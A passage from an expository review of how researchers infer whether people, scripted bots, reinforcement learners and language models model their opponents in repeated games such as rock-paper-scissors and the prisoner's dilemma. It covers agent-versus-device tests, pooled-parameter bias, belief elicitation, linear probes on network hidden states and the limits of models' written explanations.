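*M*<sub>*g*</sub> is the probability of the recorded outputs, averaged over all the agent descriptions that the observer considers, and *M*<sub>*d*</sub> is the same average over device descriptions. Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose its direction from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gave 24 situations and over 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. An agent headed for one of the balloons, with occasional errors. Some paths fitted a device better, and others fitted an agent better. A triangle could still count as an agent if it changed its goal only rarely.

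We can apply their formulas to a player that makes the winning throw in each of 12 rounds against the cycling opponent. Suppose the observer's devices respond to the opponent's last throw, and each of the three possible throws came up four times. For a device, the probability of the player's four identical responses to one of these throws is 1/15, so the probability for all three is 1/3,375. Suppose also that the observer considers three goals (winning, tying and losing) and knows how the opponent moves. With an unknown error rate, the goal of winning gives the record a probability of 1/13, or 1/39 after dividing by the number of goals. The other two goals add almost nothing to this, so the record favours an agent over a device by about 87 to 1.

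Against an opponent that always throws rock, a device needs only one response, and 12 wins favour an agent by only 2.3 to 1. The ratio also depends on how many goals the observer considers. If the observer had considered 100 candidate goals instead of three, and no other goal fitted, the cycling opponent's record would have favoured an agent by only 2.6 to 1.

A player that looks up its throws in a three-row table would get the same 87 to 1. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of result, since they say an entirely reactive system can be strongly suited to description as an agent. Their test measures whether a goal summarises the behaviour efficiently, not whether the player predicts its opponent. In this example, the observer made the prediction, because the observer had to know how the opponent moves to work out which throw would win.

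An observer could try to avoid hand-picked lists by considering every possible program and giving shorter programs more weight. But a device can then imitate any agent by including a planning program of its own. This adds only a fixed number of bits to the device's length, so the evidence for an agent over a device can never exceed a fixed ratio, however long the record is. Penalising slow programs weakens this limit, but everything may then look like an agent, because the agent descriptions are not penalised for the time spent planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

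### People and language models against bots

Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul used rock-paper-scissors to test which patterns people can detect. In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), 411 people made 129,087 throws in games of 300 rounds, each against one of 15 bots. A win was worth 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. People knew the bot's strategy was fixed, but not what it was.

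Seven of the bots followed simple rules, with 90% reliability:

- Two cycled through the three throws, in opposite directions.
- One threw whatever would have beaten the player's last throw, and another copied it.
- Two chose their next throw from their own last throw and whether it had won, lost or tied. One of these was a version of win-stay-lose-shift.
- The most complex also took into account how it had changed its throw the time before.

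The other eight bots adapted to the player. Each counted some pattern in the player's throws, predicted the next throw and played the one that would beat it. So the seven bots were reflexive agents and the eight were partner-modelling agents.

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) then had four language models play the same bots. Each model played 20 games against every bot, or 90,000 throws in all. The table compares win rates. Random throws win a third of the time, and a player that knew a fixed-rule bot's strategy would win about 90% of the time.

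| Opponent | People | GPT OSS 120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four simplest bots | Well above chance | Well above chance | Well above chance |
| The two that used the last outcome | Near chance | Near chance | Clearly better than people |
| The most complex fixed-rule bot | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance |
| The two hardest adaptive bots | Below chance | Below chance | Slightly above chance |

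The three stronger models had higher overall win rates than people because they found the patterns sooner. By the end of the game, people were winning about as often as these models. GPT OSS 120B won less often as the game went on, perhaps because it handled the growing list of past rounds badly.

The results for people agree with earlier work. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul had people play against eight adaptive bots, which the players could resist only by noticing how predictable they themselves were. *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition* similarly summarises the 2024 study as showing that people readily exploit simple transitions between throws but struggle with more complex dependencies.

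Wang and colleagues matched the two sets of games closely, but two differences may have helped the models. Before every throw, a model received the complete list of earlier rounds, whereas people saw each result once and had to remember it. The models' instructions also told them to consider the opponent's strategy. Finding a pattern sooner may therefore reflect these advantages as well as better reasoning.

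### Programs that predict the players

To explain the win rates, Wang and colleagues searched for short programs that predict each player's next throw. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps those that score well. The search began with a program that throws at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed changes, and each new program had up to ten adjustable numbers, which were fitted to the recorded games. Programs scored well if they predicted throws in games not used in the fitting and if their code was simple, as measured by a standard formula based on the number of operators and operands.

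Many programs predicted a player about equally well. The researchers kept only those that no other program beat on both fit and simplicity. From these they chose the simplest program whose score on separate test games was within 0.005 of the best. The score is roughly the probability that a program gives to the player's actual throw, so random guessing scores 1/3. The program chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, and 0.462 on new games in which every payoff was ten times larger.

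The best-fitting programs predicted all five players significantly better than a version of experience-weighted attraction that remembers the last two rounds, and at least as well as a neural network. The simpler programs chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 were nearly interchangeable, with scores differing by at most 0.017. The program for people predicted every language model significantly worse than that model's own program did, and the models' programs predicted people worse than the program for people did.

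Each chosen program combined learned values with some count of the opponent's throws:

| Player | Situations with separate values | Updates throws it did not choose | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Last round, both players | No | The opponent's recent throws |
| GPT OSS 120B | None | Yes | The opponent's recent throws |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Last round, both players | Yes | What follows each of the opponent's throws |
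| GPT 5.1 | Last round, both players | Yes | What follows each pair of the opponent's throws |

Wang and colleagues describe all five as level-1 players, which predict an opponent without accounting for the possibility that it is predicting them. This fits the players' poor results against the adaptive bots. The researchers conclude that the stronger models win more because they maintain more complex models of the opponent. They also warn that the programs are "mechanistic hypotheses" supported by their predictive accuracy, and that the players may not work this way.

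The warning is especially important for the human program. Wang and colleagues list it as forecasting the opponent's next throw and playing the best reply, but its published code appears to use the opponent's recent throws only to select among values learned from its own payoffs. If so, it is a reinforcement learner with an imprecise memory of the opponent, and therefore reflexive. The program for GPT OSS 120B, the weakest language model, does calculate each throw's expected payoff from its counts, much as fictitious play does.

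The larger counts may not explain the stronger models' advantage either. That advantage was most striking against the two bots whose next throw depended on the last outcome, and so on both players' last throws. The counts in the Gemini and GPT 5.1 programs cover only the opponent's throws, so they can't represent such a rule. The programs can still learn to respond to it through their stored values, which are separate for each combination of last throws. The stronger models' programs also update these values with payoffs they missed, which the human program doesn't. So faster learning of values could explain some of the difference in win rates even if the stronger models' programs predict no better.

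The search may also have favoured opponent models. Its instructions told Gemini to act as an expert in behavioural game theory, where such models are standard. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the programs and also summarised the ideas in those that best balanced fit and simplicity, both for the data from people and for the data from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The summaries mentioned value learning for nearly all of these programs and opponent modelling for most of those that fitted well. Running the search on the bots' own throws would help check for this bias, since eight of the bots make predictions and the other seven don't.

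### Rules that predict nearly the same moves

Even learning rules as different as reinforcement-based and belief-based learning can be hard to distinguish. Feltovich (2000), in *Reinforcement-based vs. Belief-based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric-information Games*, compared both with people's choices in games where some players had private information. Both rules predicted qualitatively similar play that cycled around the equilibrium.

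Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, tested whether four standard statistical methods could identify a player's learning rule. He simulated players with known rules and applied the methods to their moves. All four methods had difficulty identifying the right rule.

Two rules that give similar probabilities take many rounds to tell apart. Suppose a player's true rule gives a move a probability of 55% in each round and a rival rule gives it 50%. Each round then adds only about 0.005, on average, to the difference in log-likelihood, so it would take about 590 rounds to favour the true rule by 19 to 1. If the probabilities were 70% and 50%, about 36 rounds would be enough. Players close to equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors make each throw about a third of the time, so most learning rules that fit them will give similar probabilities. Estimated parameters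 have the same problem. James and Reagle used simulated bidders in *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models* to study how little some parameters of experience-weighted attraction affect behaviour.

More rounds of the same game help slowly, so Salmon designed an experiment to collect different data. The results, reported in *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, suggested that people change their decision rule as they gain experience. If so, it may not be possible to classify a person as a reinforcement learner or a belief learner for a whole game. Researchers can also ask players to predict what their opponents will do. In *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, Nyarko and Schotter found that a model based on stated beliefs predicted choices far better than either reinforcement or experience-weighted attraction.

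### Treating different people as one player

Researchers often have too few moves from each person to estimate that person's learning rule, so they fit one set of parameters to everyone. Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, shows that this can strongly favour reinforcement learning over belief learning if people's parameters differ.

As an extreme example, suppose that half the players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate 80% of the time and the other half 20%. Nobody learns, and no move depends on earlier ones. But in the combined data, a player who has just cooperated does so again 68% of the time, while a player who has just defected cooperates only 32% of the time. The last move seems to matter because it is evidence of which half the player belongs to. After eight cooperations in ten rounds, the odds that a player belongs to the more cooperative half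 are 4,096 to 1.

A reinforcement model can use this information, because its attractions depend on which moves the player made. Almost every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is positive, so each cooperation tends to raise the attraction of cooperating. A pure belief model depends only on the partner's moves, which in this example carry no information about the player. Reinforcement then fits better only because it tracks differences between individual players.

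Wilcox finds the bias both when researchers compare how well two models fit and when they estimate the weight of each kind of learning in a combined model. An estimate of δ from pooled data could therefore be too low. His remedy is to let the parameters vary between people according to some probability distribution, which greatly reduces the bias even if the assumed distribution is wrong. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) cite his result and Salmon's as part of their reason for leaving much of this work out of their review, *Learning and Equilibrium*.

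The same bias may affect the comparison of people with language models. Wang and colleagues fitted a separate set of parameters to each language model but a single set to all the people, because most had played only one game. They acknowledge that the resulting program describes average human behaviour. Given Wilcox's result, pooling may also have made people look more like reinforcement learners than they are, which could explain why the program for people lacks missed payoffs and a more detailed opponent model. One could test this by pooling the games of several different language models and checking whether the search still finds the larger opponent models.

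### When a simple learner looks like a planner

Pooling can make players with a model look as if they had none. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan (2015) describe the opposite error, in which learners without a model look as if they had one. They studied the two-step task, which psychologists and neuroscientists use to distinguish model-free from model-based reinforcement learners. The model here is of the environment, but the same reasoning applies when the environment is a partner.

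In a typical version, a subject chooses between options A and B. Option A usually leads to state X and sometimes to state Y, while option B does the reverse. Each state then gives a reward with a probability that changes over time. Suppose the subject chooses A, ends up in Y, the less likely state, and gets a reward there. A simple model-free learner will choose A again, because A was followed by a reward. A model-based learner will switch to B, because B is the more reliable way to reach Y. Researchers therefore test whether the effect of a reward on the next choice depends on whether the transition was common or rare.

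Akam and colleagues simulated various learners and found that small changes to the task can make model-free learners show the same pattern. For instance, suppose the usual transition occurs 70% of the time and, for a long period, X is rewarded 80% of the time and Y only 20%. A slow learner has come to prefer A and now chooses it 80% of the time, whatever happened on the last trial. The last column shows how often the learner repeats its previous choice.

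| Last trial | Simple model-free learner | Model-based learner | Slow learner repeats its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeats | Repeats | 76% |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeats | Switches | 50% |
| Common transition, no reward | Switches | Switches | 50% |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats | 76% |

The slow learner matches the model-based pattern even though the last trial has no effect on its next choice. A common transition with a reward, or a rare one without, usually means that the learner had chosen A, and it tends to choose A again anyway. Akam and colleagues confirm that correcting the analysis for whether the last choice was the better option can reduce this error. In this example, the slow learner repeats A 80% of the time after all four kinds of trial, so the apparent planning disappears once the observer looks only at trials on which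 the learner chose A.

No such correction works for another kind of learner they describe, which uses the place where it found a reward as a cue. It chooses A after a reward in X or no reward in Y, and B after a reward in Y or no reward in X. It can learn these four rules by trial and error during a long experiment. It then makes the same choices as a planner that judges the two states by the last trial alone, so it passes for a planner in more sophisticated analyses too.

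Akam and colleagues explain that the task must be random enough for the strategies to make different choices, but predictable enough to make planning worth the effort. An experimenter can also change the task in a way the four rules don't cover, for example by announcing that A now usually leads to Y and B to X. A planner can reverse all four responses immediately, while a learner that only has the rules must first unlearn them. The equivalent in a repeated game is to tell the player that a scripted partner will respond differently from now on, then look at the player's next move before the partner moves again.

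## Checking the outside verdict against beliefs

An outside test may wrongly classify a player as having or lacking a model of its partner, and the moves alone can't show how often this happens. To find out, researchers need separate evidence of what the player expected. They can ask human players, look inside a neural network, or read the reasons language models give for their moves.

### Asking people what they expect

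Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, had 302 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against changing partners. In half the sessions, every game lasted exactly eight rounds. In the others, each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. Mutual cooperation earned each player 51 points and mutual defection 39. If only one player defected, the defector got 63 and the cooperator 22.

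Participants played the first four games without any mention of beliefs. From the fifth game on, they also stated the chance, from 0 to 100, that their partner was cooperating in the current round. They answered after choosing their own move but before seeing their partner's, and accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning extra points. Asking the question did not significantly change how often people cooperated in the opening round.

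Averaged over all rounds, the chances of cooperation that people stated were within three percentage points of the actual rate. In 58% of cases, their forecast for the opening round was more than 20 points away from the rate they had experienced in earlier games, so they weren't simply reporting what they had seen.

People also took the length of the game into account. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, people in the open-ended games put the chance of cooperation in round 8 above 95%, while people in the eight-round games put it below 60%. The joint record up to that point is identical, so someone who expected partners to repeat their last move would have given the same forecast in both games.

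### From expected moves to expected strategies

A forecast of the next move also contains information about which strategy a person expects. Let *p*<sub>*k*</sub> be the probability that the person currently gives to the partner using strategy *k*, and let *c*<sub>*k*</sub> be 1 if that strategy would cooperate now and 0 if it would defect. The stated chance of cooperation should then be

*b* = ∑<sub>*k*</sub> *p*<sub>*k*</sub>*c*<sub>*k*</sub>

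In an example from Aoyagi and colleagues, a person thinks the partner plays always defect, always cooperate or grim trigger, and expects a 60% chance of cooperation in round 1. Of these strategies, only always defect starts with defection, so the person must give it a 40% chance. The person then defects, the partner cooperates, and the person puts the chance of cooperation in round 2 at 10%. The partner's cooperation rules out always defect, and of the other two strategies, only always cooperate would cooperate after a defection. The person must therefore have given always cooperate 10% of the remaining 60%, or 6%, at the start, and grim trigger the other 54%.

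This would not have worked if the person had cooperated in round 1, because always cooperate and grim trigger would then both have cooperated in round 2. The forecast would have been 100% however the person divided the 60% between them. Forecasts of moves, like the moves themselves, therefore don't cover situations that play never reached.

To get enough variety, Aoyagi and colleagues pooled people who played alike. They applied strategy frequency estimation, described earlier, to ten candidate strategies and assigned each person to the one that most probably produced their moves. For each group, they found the starting probabilities that best explained the group's forecasts, assuming that people update by Bayes' rule and report their beliefs with some error. Because the groups depend only on moves and the estimated beliefs only on forecasts, the method doesn't guarantee that the two will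 agree.

### How often play was a best reply

The table shows four of the groups in the open-ended games. The last column compares each group's strategy with the other nine candidates, given what the group believed.

| Strategy that fits the moves | Estimated share of people | Strategies the group expected | Quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 36% | Grim trigger 28%, tit-for-tat 25%, more lenient versions of these 33%, always defect 8% | Almost exactly the best |
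| Grim trigger | 18% | Grim trigger 80%, tit-for-tat 13% | Almost exactly the best |
| Always cooperate | 11% | Always cooperate 80%, tit-for-tat 20% | The worst |
| Always defect | 9% | Always defect 100% | Almost exactly the best |

With the lenient strategies included, groups making up an estimated 84% of people chose almost exactly the best reply to their beliefs. In the eight-round games, 38% of people chose exactly the best reply, and another 39% chose a reply that earned 86–90% as much. The main exception there was the 12% who always defected, which was close to the worst reply to their beliefs.

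Tit-for-tat and grim trigger can each be written as a two-state machine, and together they account for about half the people in the open-ended games. So people whose moves fit such a machine can have detailed beliefs about their partner that match their play.

Beliefs can also explain features of a machine that otherwise look arbitrary. In the eight-round games, some people played grim trigger for the first five rounds and then defected whatever happened. A machine for this strategy has to count rounds as well as react to defections, but its structure doesn't explain why the switch comes in round 6. This group's forecasts fit a belief that nearly all partners would start defecting in round 7, and the best reply to that is to start defecting one round earlier.

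This evidence is weak for some groups because the best-reply test is easy for them to pass. If every partner plays tit-for-tat, grim trigger or a lenient version of either, and nobody makes a mistake, all strategies that never defect first earn 51 points a round. Given what the grim trigger group believed, always cooperating would have been just as good as grim trigger. The tit-for-tat group had more reason to retaliate, because it saw an 8% chance that a partner would always defect.

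Some groups were also very small. Only about 1% of people in the open-ended games fell into the tit-for-two-tats group, but the 84% figure counts that strategy at its estimated share of 10%.

A match between beliefs and play also doesn't show that the beliefs produced the play. People generally overestimated how many others used their own strategy. Someone who defects out of habit and assumes everybody else does too will appear to be choosing the best reply to that belief. People also stated each forecast after choosing their move, so some may have made the forecast fit the move.

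People's forecasts predicted their own moves. In the open-ended games, 94% of people who put the chance that the other player would cooperate in round 1 above 50% cooperated themselves, compared with 39% of those who put it below 50%. But to show that a belief causes a move, an experimenter has to change the belief. Aoyagi and colleagues cite an experiment by Duffy and colleagues in which people knew they were playing robots that used grim trigger, and still often failed to choose the best reply.

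A second study, *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gill and Rosokha, 2024), asked people directly which strategies they expected others to choose. Here too, most people chose strategies that did well given their beliefs. Asking directly avoids having to infer strategies from forecasts, but it could prompt people to think about strategies they would not otherwise have considered.

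### Reading expectations from a network

When the player is a neural network, researchers can look for expectations that don't appear in its output. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) gave language models the payoffs of a two-move game and a history of up to 30 rounds, and asked for the next move. The opponent in each history chose between moves A and B with fixed probabilities, which weren't included in the prompt.

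As a language model processes a prompt, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Sobotka and colleagues recorded this list just before the model chose its move, and fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict the opponent's probabilities from it:

*b* = softmax(*W**h* + *c*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *W* and *c* are numbers fitted to games in which the researchers knew the right answer, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The researchers then tested the probe on games it had not been fitted to, and also asked the models the same questions in words.

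They did this with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They also used a poker game and a word game with a hidden impostor. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five tasks. When the prompt described two possible types of opponent by how often each played A, the probes identified the right type more than 75% of the time for the larger models. Accuracy fell below 65% when the types also behaved differently in different kinds of round.

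A probe might find the answer by doing the calculation itself. To check this for Llama, the researchers fitted the same kind of formula directly to the payoffs and past moves. It predicted the opponent's probabilities almost as well as the probe did, as expected, since those probabilities are close to the frequencies of past moves. For this task, the probe may therefore show only that the network stores a record of those moves. But the formula did no better than chance at identifying the opponent's type, while the probe did much better, so the network must have done part of that calculation.

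### Expectations that barely affect play

Sobotka and colleagues compared the models' moves with the best replies to the probabilities decoded by the probes. Playing those replies would have earned more in about 95% of games, and the losses from not playing them were large. Llama's payoffs were only 34% of the way from random play to the best possible play, and best replies to its decoded expectations would have closed 96% of the remaining gap. The size of the losses matters because even a model that chose the better move 99% of the time would gain a little by choosing it every time.

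One reason was that Llama was biased toward the letter A. It often gave the best reply a probability above 0.9 when that reply was labeled A, but usually a much lower one when it was labeled B. Swapping the labels confirmed that the bias came from the letter, not its position in the list.

An observer who fitted learning rules to these moves would find that the player prefers one label and responds weakly to its opponent, and might well conclude that the player has no model of the opponent. That conclusion would be right if the decoded expectations had no effect on the moves, because an agent counts as modelling its partner only if it uses its predictions.

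To test whether the model's expectations about its opponent affect its moves, the researchers changed its hidden state. They added the numbers that the probe associates with a different opponent, then checked whether the model's choice moved towards what it would do against that opponent. It did in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance, so the expectations influence the moves, but not reliably. The test may understate the effect, because the probe may have captured only part of what the network uses.

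The gap is smaller in some newer models. The researchers had no access to GPT-5.4 mini's hidden states, so they could only ask it to state its expectations in words. Best replies to those stated expectations would have earned more in 8.5% of games with two moves and 28% of games with three. Models that reasoned in writing before answering mostly lost the preference for particular letters.

The same work contains a possible example of the opposite error. When the prompt described the two types of opponent only by their payoffs, a model had to work out how each type would play. The probes were least accurate in this case, but Llama chose a best reply to the true type 94% of the time. An observer who saw only those choices would probably assume that Llama had identified the type, but Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have responded directly to the history and payoffs without doing so.

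There may be a simpler explanation. These types are defined by their equilibrium strategies, and with the payoffs in the researchers' sample prompt, an opponent that plays its equilibrium strategy makes A and B equally good for the model, so either move is a best reply. If many of the games were like this, a high rate would not show skill, whether or not that skill involved modeling the opponent.

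### Planning in an agent trained without a model

In the language models, editing the decoded expectation had only a modest effect. A similar experiment on an agent that plays Sokoban gave a clearer result. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung, Usman Anwar and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned Sokoban from rewards alone. Its designers gave it no model of how the puzzle works and no procedure for searching ahead. Bush and colleagues fitted linear probes to test whether the network represented, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which they would next push a box off it. The probes could read out both, often many moves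 in advance. Together, these directions formed a route, which the network extended and corrected as it computed.

The causal test used puzzles with a short route and a longer one. Adding the pattern for the longer route to the network's internal state usually led the agent to take that route, so the network was using the plan to choose its moves.

"Model-free" therefore describes how the agent was trained, not what it learned. An observer who assumed from the training method that the agent had only habits would have been wrong. Sokoban has no second player, so the result doesn't show that such training produces models of partners. But a planner in a repeated game has to predict its partner, so the same kind of training could plausibly produce a model of the partner there.

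### Reasons that agents write down

Language models can also explain their moves in ordinary words. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) collected private explanations in 320 games played by GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Sonnet and Gemini. In each period, the agents chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. With two agents, the payoffs are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting.

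In the basic version, 52 of 80 games ended in an attack, 51 of them in the first period. The joint record of a game that ends in the first period is one round long, so it contains almost no evidence about why an agent attacked. GPT-5 gave one possible reason in its explanation for one game: "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". This argument compares worst cases and doesn't require predicting the other agent's move. Another agent might attack because it expects to be attacked, and the record would look the same.

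When Chupilkin told the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, every game ended in an attack. In their explanations, the agents more often reasoned backwards from the last period, when both would have a reason to attack. Chupilkin sorted the explanations by recurring phrases, and the share containing this reasoning rose from 1% in the basic version to 27%.

This shift doesn't show that the reasoning caused the attacks. The prompt, which included the sentence about ten periods, shapes both the move and the explanation, so the two could change together without either affecting the other, as when two players base their moves on the same coin flip. Chupilkin also warns that the explanations are generated text and not certain evidence of hidden mental states.

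The prompt asked for the action first, then a message, then the reasoning. If a model wrote them in that order without thinking beforehand, its explanation came too late to affect that move. It could still affect later moves, because each agent received its own past explanations in the following periods.

Sobotka and colleagues found that their models' stated expectations were usually less accurate than those the probes found, so a written account can leave out information that the network has. When they added the decoded expectations to the prompt, the models' choices changed considerably, but their payoffs did not consistently improve. Asking an agent to write down what it expects may therefore create a link between expectation and move that was weak or absent before.

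An experimenter could test for such a link by replacing an agent's past explanation with a different one while keeping the recorded moves the same. If the next move changed, the text would have some influence on play. If it didn't, the explanation might accompany the move without influencing it, or the agent might be recomputing its reasons each time.

### The two errors

The language models show how an outside test can miss a partner model. The slow learner from the previous section is the clearest case of wrongly inferring a model, because its programmers knew exactly what it contained. However, its two-step task involves an environment rather than a partner.

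| Error | Case | What the moves suggest | What is inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner model missed | Llama 3.1 70B in two-move games | A preference for the letter A and a weak response to the opponent | An accurate expectation about the opponent that only partly affects the moves |
| Partner model wrongly inferred | Slow learner in the two-step task | A planner that knows which option leads where | Values learned from past rewards, with no predictions of what follows each option |
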